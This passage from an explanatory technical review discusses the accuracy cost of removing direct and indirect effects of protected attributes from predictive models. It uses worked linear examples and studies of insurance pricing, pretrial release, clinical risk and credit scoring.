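For each pathway, the fairness-utility ratio is the average reduction in the group gap divided by the average excess loss. In the linear model it is $0.5/0.125 = 4$ for the direct effect and $0.5/1.125 = 0.44$ for the indirect effect. Per unit of squared error, removing the direct effect therefore closes nine times as much of the gap. (Plečko and Bareinboim subtract the old gap from the new one, so in their linear example the ratios are negative.)

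Writing the ratios in terms of the model's coefficients shows where the factor of nine comes from:

$$\text{direct: } \frac{4}{a+gb}, \qquad \text{indirect: } \frac{4}{a + gb + 4gs^2/b}.$$

Both denominators contain the group gap, $a+gb$. The indirect effect has an extra term because dropping $W$ also discards the variation $s^2$ within each group. When $a = gb = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, that term is 8 and the gap is 1.

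The factor also depends on how the analyst removes the indirect effect. If the analyst uses the most accurate predictors that satisfy the definition, instead of ones that drop $W$, the average accuracy loss from removing the direct effect stays at 0.125, but the average loss from removing the indirect effect falls to 0.57. The indirect effect's ratio doubles to 0.88, which reduces the direct effect's advantage from a factor of nine to 4.5.

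Plečko and Bareinboim also define a ratio for every single step, and prove that a pathway's overall ratio is a weighted average of its step ratios. Each step's weight is its share of the pathway's loss, summed over all orders. Removing the direct effect has a ratio of $0.5/0.0625 = 8$ as a first step and $0.5/0.1875 = 2.67$ as a second step. The second step accounts for three quarters of the loss, so the overall ratio is

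$$\tfrac14 \times 8 + \tfrac34 \times 2.67 = 4.$$

The steps that reduce accuracy the most carry the most weight. An employer who plans to remove only the direct effect would get a ratio of 8, twice the headline figure.

### When the ratio misleads

This ratio is unstable when the excess loss, its denominator, is close to zero. If a removal reduces the gap by 0.05 and has an estimated excess loss of 0.010, with a standard error of 0.005, the ratio is 5. Raising the excess loss by two standard errors would lower the ratio to 2.5, and lowering it by two would make the ratio infinite. In such cases, the gap reduction and the excess loss, each with a margin of error, are more informative than the ratio.

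The denominator can also be small even when neither effect is small. If men in the linear model instead have lower values of the mediator than women, with $b = -0.5$, the direct effect is still 0.5 in men's favour, but the indirect effect is 0.5 in women's favour, so the gap is zero. Removing the direct effect first still adds 0.0625 to the loss, but removing it after the indirect effect lowers the loss by 0.0625, from 1.0625 to 1.

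Removing an effect can have a negative cost when another effect has already been removed, because only the unconstrained predictor is guaranteed to have the lowest loss. When the indirect effect has been removed but the direct effect has not, the matching rule makes the model predict 0.5 more for men than for women, although both earn the same on average. Removing the direct effect corrects this error.

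The average excess loss of the direct effect is then exactly zero. Plečko and Bareinboim set the ratio to zero in this case, which is the same score that a pathway gets when removing it costs something and doesn't change the gap at all. A slight change in the mediator makes the ratio jump:

| $b$ | Group gap before removal | Average cost of removing direct effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00125 | 400 |
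| −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| −0.51 | −0.01 | −0.00125 | −400 |

In all three rows, removing the direct effect lowers men's average prediction by 0.5 relative to women's. This creates a gap of about 0.5 in women's favour where there was hardly any before, but under the ratio it counts as a reduction. The weighted-average interpretation also fails, because the two steps in the first row have weights of 25 and −24.

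Audoly and colleagues warn that the shares can be misleading as proportions of the total if the function under analysis takes negative values. In the last row, however, the direct effect has a negative share even though all four excess losses are zero or positive. Ruling out negative shares would require every further removal to leave the loss unchanged or raise it, and the matching rule doesn't ensure that.

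The ratios also depend on the choice of loss. If the analyst uses root mean squared error instead of mean squared error in the original linear model, the ratios change from 4 and 0.44 to 10.6 and 1.10, and the direct effect's advantage changes from 9 times to 9.6 times. That change is small, but the square root affects later steps more than earlier ones, so the ranking could differ in other models. With mean squared error, the ratios also depend on units. Recording pay in cents instead of dollars multiplies the gap by 100 and the squared error by 10,000, which divides every ratio by 100. Root mean squared error avoids this problem, but Plečko and Bareinboim use it only for salaries. Their salary ratios are therefore not comparable with their ratios for reoffending and credit default, which use the AUROC.

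### Training the predictors

Finding the eight predictors is the difficult part in practice. Each must meet four conditions at once: one for the direct effect, one for the indirect effect, and one for the spurious effect in each group. Plečko and Bareinboim turn the conditions into penalties and train a neural network to minimise

$$E[L(Y,f)] + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4} \big(\mathrm{Eff}_j(f) - t_j\big)^2,$$

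where the target $t_j$ is zero for an effect that the analyst wants to remove, and equals the outcome's own effect otherwise. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too small, the network violates the constraints. If it is too large, the network may predict poorly. The procedure therefore searches for a suitable value:

1. Split the data into a training part and an evaluation part. Set the lower limit for $\lambda$ to zero and the upper limit to some large number.
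2. Train a network with $\lambda$ halfway between the limits.
3. Estimate the four effects on the evaluation data and test whether each one equals its target.
4. If any test rejects, the penalty was too weak, and the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. If none does, it becomes the new upper limit.
5. Repeat until the limits are closer together than a chosen precision.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16 units each, and were trained from five random starting points. Each experiment took less than an hour on a laptop.

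Step 4 is the weak point, because a test's failure to reject does not show that there is no violation. The search makes this worse by selecting the weakest penalty that passes, so the remaining effects tend to be about as large as they can be without the tests detecting them.

The linear model gives an idea of the size of the error. If the other effects stay at their targets, reducing the direct effect from 0.5 to $u$ costs $(0.5-u)^2/4$, and the penalty adds $\lambda u^2$. The sum is smallest at

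$$u = \frac{0.5}{1+4\lambda}.$$

The remaining effect shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.1, a fifth of the original. If the evaluation sample is small enough that the standard error is also 0.1, this predictor passes a test at the 5% level about 83% of the time. The analyst would then report an excess loss of 0.04 instead of 0.0625, and a first-step ratio of 10 instead of 8. Small samples therefore make removal appear to add less loss, and to remove more of the effect per unit of added loss, than it does.

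The same penalty leaves more of an effect when removing that effect loses more accuracy. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves two thirds of the original indirect effect of 0.5, using the predictor that loses the least accuracy. The search has to raise $\lambda$ until even this pathway passes its test, and with little data it may stop much too early.

The tests can also err in the other direction. Four independent tests at the 5% level reject at least one true hypothesis about 19% of the time, which pushes the penalty up needlessly. The search also relies on a stronger penalty never turning a pass into a failure, but with random starting points it can. The published procedure returns the last network it trained, even if that network failed its tests or no penalty up to the upper limit would pass.

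A safer rule would be to accept a predictor only if the confidence interval for every effect lies within a stated tolerance of its target. Small samples would then make predictors harder rather than easier to accept. Plečko and Bareinboim expect their method to improve as the data grow but do not derive a rate. For a different family of constrained predictors, *FADE* (2021) proves that the amount by which squared unfairness exceeds its permitted level shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves the bound.

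For squared error, the penalty weight has a closed-form solution, so the analyst does not need to search for it. Under log loss, Nabi and colleagues found no ready formula for the weight, so the analyst has to search, but each candidate weight gives a predictor in closed form without retraining. Nabi and Benkeser showed that stating the constraint in log-odds makes the log-loss solution as simple as the one for squared error. These formulas avoid the arbitrary stopping point, though they still depend on estimates of the gradient.

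### Dividing the loss among single mediators

An employer may want separate figures for education, family status and type of work rather than a single figure for all mediators. Plečko and Bareinboim extend the method to $m$ pathways: the direct effect, one pathway for each confounder and one for each mediator. The same definitions apply, with the average taken over $m!$ orders.

The Census data have three confounders and three groups of mediators. With the direct effect, that makes seven pathways, which can be removed in 5,040 different orders. The number of predictors grows more slowly, because each predictor depends on which effects have been removed, not the order. Seven pathways need $2^7 = 128$ predictors, and ten need 1,024, compared with 3.6 million orders. Even so, if each search takes ten rounds with five starting points, 128 predictors require 6,400 training runs. Every search also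 has to pass more tests, one for each pathway.

Audoly and colleagues recommend grouping factors to keep the computation manageable, but grouping can alter the results. In a linear model with squared error, splitting the mediators into finer groups leaves the direct effect's share unchanged, because the loss contains only terms for single effects and pairs of effects. With root mean squared error or AUROC, the same split may change that share.

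Splitting the mediators also requires more causal knowledge, because the analyst must decide how they affect one another. If education affects occupation, data cannot identify the effect of sex on pay that runs through education but not occupation. Computing it would require knowing what a person would earn if their pay were set as if they had a man's education but their occupation were chosen as if they had a woman's. Nabi and Benkeser call a variable in education's position a "recanting witness". The analyst can still identify the total effect that passes through education, including the part that continues through occupation, and attribute to occupation only the effect that passes through it without passing through education.

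Some combinations of removals are impossible even with full knowledge of the equations. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the influence along a path as the product of the derivatives along its arrows. Removing a path therefore means setting at least one of its arrows to zero, while keeping a path means preserving all of them. These requirements conflict if every arrow on a forbidden path also lies on some permitted path. For example, an employer might forbid the path sex → education → occupation → pay, but permit sex → education → occupation → working hours → pay and sex → occupation → pay. The first permitted path shares the forbidden path's first two arrows, and the second shares its last. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a suitable predictor to exist, and an algorithm for finding a compromise when one doesn't.

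## Removing the direct effect: methods and measured costs

The simplest way to remove the direct effect is to delete the protected attribute and refit the model on the remaining variables (unawareness). An analyst can instead fit the model with the attribute and average it out when making predictions (full-model averaging), or add a penalty that shrinks the direct effect during training. In most measured cases, none of these methods reduces accuracy much. But they leave different gaps between groups, because a refitted model partly reconstructs the missing attribute from the other inputs.

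### What unawareness leaves behind

In the linear model of pay, where the direct and indirect effects of sex are both 0.5, a regression of pay on occupation alone gives occupation a weight of

$$\hat g = g + a\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)} = 1 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.125}{1.0625} = 1.059.$$

The extra 0.059 is a proxy effect. Men have higher values of $W$ on average, so the regression uses $W$ partly as a stand-in for sex. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

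Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in sex that a linear regression on the remaining inputs explains, which is 5.9% here. Then

$$\text{excess loss} = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)(1-R^2) = 0.059, \qquad \text{group gap} = gb + aR^2 = 0.529.$$

Removing the direct effect in full has an accuracy cost of 0.0625 and leaves a gap of 0.50. So unawareness avoids a fraction $R^2$ of the accuracy cost and leaves the same fraction of the direct effect in the gap. This holds for any linear model, regardless of the number of inputs.

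A model that does not use sex as an input technically has no direct effect of sex. The reconstructed part makes the indirect effect 0.529 instead of 0.50, which violates the matching rule.

The table shows what happens as the groups move apart on the mediator, with the direct effect held at 0.5.

| $b$ (difference between groups on $W$) | $R^2$ | Cost of unawareness | Direct effect left in the gap |
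|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.019 | 0.35 |

With enough other inputs, a model may be able to infer sex almost perfectly. Dropping sex then barely changes the model's predictions or their accuracy. A small loss of accuracy after deleting an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the attribute had little direct effect. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give a version of this result for models of any form, in which the squared error added by dropping the attribute equals the variance that remains in the full model's prediction once the other inputs are known.

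Unawareness can also widen a gap when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. With a direct effect of −0.5 in the linear model, dropping sex raises the gap from 0 to 0.47. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports that, in a simulation with real mortgage data, restricting a pricing algorithm's inputs sometimes had little effect on disparities and sometimes increased them.

An analyst with data on the attribute can measure proxy effects by fitting the model with and without it and comparing the weights on the other inputs. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), Colorado's insurance regulator based a 2023 draft rule on this approach, and the US Federal Trade Commission had used it in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income. A simpler check is to predict the attribute from the other inputs. Accurate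 prediction shows only that proxy effects are possible, because a variable can predict a person's race without the pricing model using it as a proxy for race.

### Averaging the attribute out

Full-model averaging has two steps. The analyst fits the best model $\mu(x,z,w)$ with the attribute included. To predict for a new person, the analyst computes the prediction for each value of the attribute and averages them with fixed weights, usually the groups' shares of the population:

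$$h(z,w) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mu(x,z,w).$$

Because the first step includes sex, occupation does not pick up any of sex's effect as a proxy. In the linear model, the averaged predictor is $0.25 + W$, which removes the direct effect entirely and leaves the indirect effect unchanged.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind for cases where critics object to variables such as zip codes and credit scores because they correlate with race. They concluded that it removes the proxy effects and predicts better than banning those variables outright. In the linear model, the accuracy loss from banning occupation as well as sex is 1.25, twenty times the loss from averaging sex out. IZA World of Labor (2021) describes the same averaging as an option for governments that use statistical models to assign jobseekers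 to programmes, and notes that it lowers both predictive power and the risk of discrimination.

Lindholm and colleagues developed the idea for insurance, where EU law requires prices that do not depend on gender. They call $h$ the discrimination-free price. Their example uses invented health insurance data covering 589 units of exposure, which can be read as policies. Women claim more often than men, and smokers somewhat more often than non-smokers of the same sex. Women make up 85% of smokers but 30% of non-smokers.

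If the insurer ignores gender, it expects 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker. Averaging over gender gives 0.200 and 0.184. The surcharge for smoking falls from 0.053 to 0.016, so about 70% of the original surcharge came from using smoking as a proxy for being a woman.

Lindholm and colleagues report the share of costs that women would pay under each price. The other two columns follow from their claim counts.

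| Price | Women's share of costs | Gap in expected claims per 100 policies | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gender | 53.6% | 6.7 | 0 |
| Unawareness | 47.8% | 2.3 | 0.00065 |
| Gender averaged out | 45.7% | 0.7 | 0.00092 |

These losses in accuracy are small relative to the total squared error but large relative to the variance that the price using gender explains. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, their variance is about 0.19, so even the larger excess adds only half a percent to the squared error. But most of that error is chance variation that no insurer could predict. The price that uses gender explains just 0.0012 of the 0.19. Unawareness loses more than half of that explained variance, and averaging loses about three quarters.

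If the attribute has no direct effect, the averaged and unaware prices are the same, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out, so the choice of procedure doesn't matter. Averaging doesn't by itself equalise the groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of a price that has no proxy effect and still fails the three most popular criteria of group fairness. Averaging achieves full parity only if the other inputs are unrelated to the group. In that case, averaging the groups' intercepts is the most accurate way to give both groups the same distribution of predictions in a linear model, as Tierny, Charpentier and Hu recount in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025).

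Averaging has two practical drawbacks. First, the averaged prices may not add up to total claims. In the smoking example, they bring in 110.77, while claims come to 112. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by raising the weight on women's prices from 44.8% to 48.3%. Second, averaging requires a prediction for every combination of inputs, including some that never occur. If one input is "attended a girls' college", the data contain no men with that value, so the insurer has to extrapolate or drop the variable.

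The insurer also needs to know its customers' protected attributes, which may be hard to collect. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. From the permitted inputs, the network predicts a price for each sex and the probability that the customer is a woman. Customers of unknown sex still contribute to training, because the average of the two prices, weighted by that probability, should match their claims. On 100,000 simulated policies with complete records, the network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one (its divergence from the true claim rates was 0.28 thousandths, against 0.22). When many records lacked the customer's sex, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained on the complete records alone.

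### Pretrial release in New York City

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) provides the most detailed comparison on real data. It uses 264,379 criminal cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City courts released a Black or white man before trial. The outcome was whether he missed a later court date, which happened in 16% of cases with Black defendants and 10% with white defendants. The inputs were age, current charges, past convictions, past missed appearances and average income in the county of arrest.

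In a linear regression that included race, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with otherwise the same recorded inputs. Dropping race changed the other weights. A drink-driving charge, which was three times as common among white defendants, lowered predicted risk by 6.4 points with race in the model and by 7.2 points without it. Being ten years older lowered predicted risk by 2.6 points with race and 2.8 points without it.

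The gap between the groups' average predicted risks is about 5.6 points with race included, 2.4 with race dropped and 2.1 with race averaged out. These figures come from multiplying the published weights by the differences between the groups' average inputs. Dropping race therefore left about a tenth of the direct effect in place.

Accuracy fell only slightly. The full model explained 4.5% of the variance in missed appearances, and the model without race explained 4.3%. The 4.5% that Yang and Dobbie list for the averaged model is its fit before they average race out. By the formula $a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, averaging lowers that figure by about 0.18 percentage points, to 4.3%.

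They then simulated releasing the 50%, 70% or 90% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. For the last column, they fitted the model to white defendants only and applied it to all defendants.

| | Race included | Race dropped | Race averaged out | White defendants' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% released:** Black share | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Missed court | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
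| **70% released:** Black share | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Missed court | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |
| **90% released:** Black share | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| Missed court | 12.58% | 12.61% | 12.60% | 12.90% |

Black defendants made up 76% of the sample. At a 50% release rate, dropping race closes nearly half of the gap between that figure and the Black share of released defendants, and averaging race out raises that share by almost another percentage point. Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race out citywide, instead of dropping it, would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, with 76 more missed appearances. Because the release rate is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have been released.

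These results describe only the roughly 85% of defendants whom judges released. Nobody knows how often the others would have missed court, and the weights might differ for them.

### Why so many decisions can change at so little cost

In the New York simulation, dropping race at a 50% release rate gives about 7,800 of 132,000 places to different people but adds only around 40 missed appearances. The people who gain or lose a place all have risks close to the cutoff, so replacing one with another barely changes the number of missed appearances.

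A screening example makes the argument more precise. Suppose that detecting a case of disease is worth 1 unit and screening a person costs $t$ units. Screening someone with risk $r$ then has a net benefit of $r - t$, so a doctor should screen everyone whose risk is above $t$. Let $u$ be the person's estimated risk after the analyst removes race. The decision changes only if $t$ lies between $r$ and $u$, and the loss is then $|r-t|$, which is at most $|r-u|$.

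If removing race lowers the risk estimates by a small amount $\delta$, and $q$ is the density of people around the threshold, about $q\delta$ people lose their screening, each at an average loss of $\delta/2$. The total is

$$\frac{q\,\delta^2}{2}.$$

For example, suppose estimates fall by 2 percentage points and each percentage point of risk near the threshold contains 3% of patients. Then 6% of patients get a different decision, but the total loss is equivalent to missing 6 cases per 10,000 patients. Halving the shift would cut the loss to a quarter.

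Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*. They took established models that use race to predict the risk of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and averaged their predictions over race. The new predictions were badly miscalibrated for some racial groups. But at least 95% of people received the same decision for each disease, and the rest had risks near the decision threshold, so the overall loss of clinical benefit was small. The same group had earlier found this pattern in diabetes screening. They expected race to matter more when care is rationed.

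The argument assumes that acting and not acting are equally good at the threshold. It also concerns the total loss, which may fall mostly on one group. If removing race lowers the estimates for a high-risk minority, the people who miss out on screening are from that minority.

### Penalties and flexible models

Averaging relies on the fitted model to separate the attribute's influence from that of the other inputs, which machine-learning methods do not always do. The legal scholar Talia Gillis, whose objection Yang and Dobbie discuss, applied the lasso, a regression method that drops inputs that add little to the prediction. It kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others. When the lasso drops race, the other inputs carry its proxy effects, and averaging over race leaves the predictions unchanged.

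Yang and Dobbie reply that an analyst can first subtract from each input the part predictable from race, then train any model on the adjusted inputs. This removes more than their averaging procedure, though they present it as a variant. In the linear model, the adjusted occupation index has the same average for men and women, so predictions from it show no gap between the groups. This removes both the direct and indirect effects, and the accuracy loss is 0.25 instead of 0.0625. The multi-task network avoids both problems because its structure makes it predict a separate price for each group.

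A penalty is another option. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, in *Counterfactual fairness*, developed one at the credit bureau Experian (their title refers to removing direct effects, not to the stricter requirement that usually has this name). Their model never receives the protected attribute as an input, so the penalty acts on proxy effects:

1. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group from the other inputs.
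2. At each training step, regress the model's current predictions on that probability and on actual group membership.
3. Penalise the weight on group membership, and also the weight on the probability if it exceeds a target computed from the data.

In simulated data, two of the inputs correlated with the protected attribute but did not influence the outcome. As the penalty grew, the model's weights on these two inputs shrank towards zero.

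Di Stefano and colleagues then tried the method on the Adult census data, comparing men and women, and on 71,809 of Experian's credit records, comparing people over and under 50. The table shows results without the penalty (equivalent to unawareness) and with the strongest penalty. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. For credit, they measured precision, the share of approved customers who did not default.

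| Data and model | Accuracy or precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, can pick up complicated patterns that logistic regression misses. On the credit data they produced a gap of 28 points between the groups without seeing anyone's age, although actual repayment rates differed by only 15 points. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that logistic regression was too inflexible to absorb the direct effect through the other inputs. That would fit the formula for unawareness, in which better proxies mean that deleting the protected attribute reduces accuracy less but also removes less of the direct effect.

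Removing the proxy effects from the trees lowered precision by 7 points, the largest loss in the table. This loss is hard to interpret. Because the approval cutoff stayed at a predicted repayment chance of 85%, the penalty may also have changed how many people the model approved, which affects precision.

### When removing the direct effect is expensive

Removing a large direct effect greatly reduces accuracy. In the linear model, removing a direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.0625 to the squared error, while removing one of 2 adds 1, which doubles the error. The threshold argument also weakens, because larger shifts affect people whose risk is far from the cutoff.

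Deleting a term from an existing formula without refitting puts all the error on one group. In the linear model, this has an accuracy cost of 0.125, twice that of averaging. For example, doctors use a blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the standard American equation used to include a term for Black patients. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the alternatives with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated Black patients' filtration rate by a median of 3.7 units (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). With the race term deleted, it underestimated the rate by 7.1. A refitted equation without race underestimated it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 for everyone else. Compared with deletion, refitting halved the error for Black patients by shifting part of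 it to other patients.

Accuracy can also suffer when an input means different things in different groups. Suppose that the mediator has the same distribution for men and women, with mean 0 and variance 1, but raises men's pay by 1.5 per unit and women's by 0.5. The natural direct effect of sex is zero, because men's advantage at high values of $W$ cancels their disadvantage at low values. A predictor that keeps sex therefore satisfies the average constraint at no cost. But deleting sex or averaging it out forces both groups onto a common weight of 1, which costs

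$$\left(\frac{1.5-0.5}{2}\right)^2 E[W^2] = 0.25.$$

This loss in accuracy is four times the loss from removing a direct effect of 0.5. Even when the measured direct effect is near zero, an employer may lose a lot of accuracy by deleting sex from the predictor's inputs.

Yang and Dobbie's results show signs of such differences. In the combined data, a drug charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 3.8 percentage points, but among white defendants it made almost no difference. A property charge lowered the risk in the combined data but raised it among white defendants. Applying white defendants' weights to everyone made little difference to missed appearances at low release rates, but at a 90% release rate it raised them by 0.29 points compared with dropping race, far more than any other change in the table.

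In medicine, the quality of records can produce the same problem. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 American adults. A reported family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, and the researchers linked this to less reliable documentation of Black families' histories. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the Black share of the group classed as high-risk, which could give more Black patients access to screening. Dropping race helped Black defendants in New York, where a high score meant jail, but it works against Black patients here because a high score brings medical care.

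## Constraining mediators: four methods and their costs

To remove the indirect effect of sex on predicted pay, an employer has to change how the model uses occupation. The employer can drop occupation, or keep it but choose predictions for which the average indirect effect of sex is zero. It can also replace each man's occupation with the one he would have had if he were a woman. An employer with data on several mediators can constrain only some of them.

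The table compares the excess losses in the linear model, where the direct and indirect effects of sex are both 0.5.

| Method | Only indirect effect removed | Both effects removed | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping $W$ | 1.0625 | 1.25 | Everything $W$ reveals about individuals |
| Forcing the effect to zero (cheapest predictor) | 0.50 | 0.69 | Most of what $W$ reveals about men |
| Adjusting $W$ | 0.0625 | 0.25 | The average difference between the groups |

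### Dropping the mediator or forcing its effect to zero

Dropping $W$ greatly reduces accuracy and may not narrow the gap between men's and women's predictions. The figure of 1.0625 assumes that the weight on sex stays at 0.5. If the analyst refits the model on sex alone, that weight rises to 1, because sex now acts as a proxy for occupation instead of the reverse. The excess loss is then 1, and the gap is still 1.

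The strictest version of this method drops every variable that the protected attribute influences. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the resulting predictor is counterfactually fair, because a person's remaining inputs would be the same if they belonged to the other group. They also acknowledged that many problems have few such inputs, if any.

Forcing the average effect to zero loses less accuracy than adjustment and requires less causal knowledge. Researchers can compute an average effect from ordinary data, but adjustment requires a counterfactual value for every person. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations used to compute these values, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. They still prefer to constrain effects on individuals, because opposite effects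 can cancel out in an average.

### Adjusting the mediator

Adjustment keeps the weight on occupation but replaces $W$ with a substitute that sex does not influence. In the linear model the substitute is $W - bX$, which lowers each man's index by 0.5 and leaves women's alone. The predictor becomes

$$f = aX + g(W - bX) + c.$$

Compared with the unconstrained predictor, men's predictions fall by $gb = 0.5$ relative to women's. With the best intercept, the excess loss is $g^2b^2/4 = 0.0625$, the smallest possible for any change that narrows the gap by 0.5. The rankings within each sex do not change.

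If the analyst also removes the direct effect, the predictor is counterfactually fair. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the least that this requirement can cost. Let $U$ stand for everything about a person that sex does not influence, and let $m_1(U)$ and $m_0(U)$ be the expected outcomes for such a person as a man and as a woman. For squared error,

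$$\text{excess loss} = \mathrm{Var}(X)\; E\big[(m_1(U) - m_0(U))^2\big].$$

A counterfactually fair prediction can depend only on $U$. Among people with the same $U$, a share $p$ are men with expected outcome $m_1$ and the rest are women with expected outcome $m_0$. The best single prediction is the weighted average $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, which adds $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2$ to the squared error. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $X$, averaging over $U$ gives the formula.

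In the linear model, being a man raises expected pay by 1 for everyone, so the loss of accuracy is $\tfrac14 \times 1^2 = 0.25$. The proof also gives the optimal predictor, which averages an unconstrained model's predictions for the person as they are and for their counterfactual self, weighted by the groups' shares of the population.

Because the formula squares each person's difference before averaging, opposite effects do not cancel. If being a man raised pay by 1 for half of the population and lowered it by 1 for the other half, the average effect would be zero, but counterfactual fairness would still increase the mean squared error by 0.25. For yes-or-no outcomes under log loss, the increase in loss is the mutual information between sex and the outcome given $U$, which measures how much information sex adds about the outcome once $U$ is known.

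### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has two assumptions. First, $U$ must be independent of the protected attribute, which rules out confounding. If age is part of $U$, a workforce whose men are older than its women on average violates this assumption. Second, the relation between $U$ and the recorded inputs must be invertible within each group, so that a person's sex and occupation determine their $U$ exactly. The linear model satisfies this, because subtracting $bX$ from $W$ leaves the person's noise term.

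Binary mediators, such as whether someone holds a degree, behave differently. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women hold a degree, that a degree adds 1 to pay, and that sex has no direct effect on pay. Suppose also that everyone who would hold a degree as a woman would hold one as a man. Then 20% of people would hold a degree only as men, and the formula gives an accuracy cost of $\tfrac14 \times 0.2 = 0.05$.

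But the records do not show who these people are. Some men with degrees would have had one as women and others would not, so a man with a degree must receive the same prediction as women with and without one. A man without a degree would also have lacked one as a woman, so he must receive that prediction too. A model that uses only sex and degrees must therefore ignore degrees, at an accuracy cost of 0.25, five times what the formula gives.

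Zhou and colleagues expect a strong association between $U$ and the inputs to be enough in practice. They tested this on data simulated from law-school records, where they knew the true counterfactuals but hid them from the models. A version of their averaging method, trained on estimated counterfactuals as well as real records, had lower error than two earlier methods at the same level of unfairness.

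They also bounded the effect that remains when the counterfactuals are wrong. If the estimated mediator is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the prediction changes by at most $L$ per unit of the mediator, the remaining effect is at most $L\varepsilon$. The linear model reaches this bound. If an analyst's estimate of $b$ is off by 0.1, an effect of 0.1 remains in the predictions.

### Why two tests disagree about the same predictor

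With both effects removed, the adjusted predictor in the linear model is

$$f = W - 0.5X + 0.5.$$

An auditor who tests each pathway on the recorded inputs will find two violations. Changing sex from woman to man while holding $W$ fixed lowers the prediction by 0.5, a direct effect against men. Changing $W$ from what a person would have had as a woman to what they would have had as a man raises the prediction by 0.5, an indirect effect in men's favour. The two effects cancel for every individual, so the predictor still passes the test of counterfactual fairness.

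Kusner and colleagues noted in a supplement that the attribute will generally affect a counterfactually fair prediction if the other inputs stay fixed. The comparison is then between people who stand at different points relative to their own group. For example, a man and a woman with $W = 1$ have the same occupation index, but he is 0.5 above the average man and she is 1 above the average woman.

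In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A red car is therefore weaker evidence of aggression in a driver from that group, and an accurate insurer would charge that driver less than other owners of red cars. In a linear model, predicting accidents from colour and race is counterfactually fair and loses no accuracy, while predicting them from colour alone overcharges the group.

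The disagreement is sharper when the employer adjusts occupation but wants to keep the direct effect. Because $a$ and $gb$ are both 0.5, the terms in $X$ cancel and the predictor is $f = W + 0.25$. Averaging sex out to remove the *direct* effect gives the same predictor. Whether this predictor has removed the direct or the indirect effect depends on whether the pathway runs through recorded or adjusted occupation.

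A causally fair predictor is defined using the recorded mediator, so adjustment does not count as removing the indirect effect. This definition is part of the reason that constraining mediators reduces accuracy so much. Adjustment loses less accuracy, but when it is used to remove both the direct and indirect effects, the predictor uses sex explicitly and gives men lower predictions than women in the same occupation, which a ban on direct effects is meant to prevent.

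### From the law-school experiment to FairPFN

In an early study, Kusner and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a predictor must be counterfactually fair, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and law-school entrance exam scores. They considered the earlier grades and exam scores biased by race and sex, so a fair model could not use any of the recorded inputs unmodified.

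They built two fair predictors. The first used an estimate of a hidden trait, knowledge, which they assumed influences earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades. For the second, they regressed earlier grades and exam scores on race and sex and kept only the residuals, which is the linear form of mediator adjustment.

| Predictor | Root mean squared error | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
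| All inputs | 0.873 | 0 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 | 0.037 |
| Residuals | 0.918 | 0.081 |
| Hidden knowledge | 0.929 | 0.101 |

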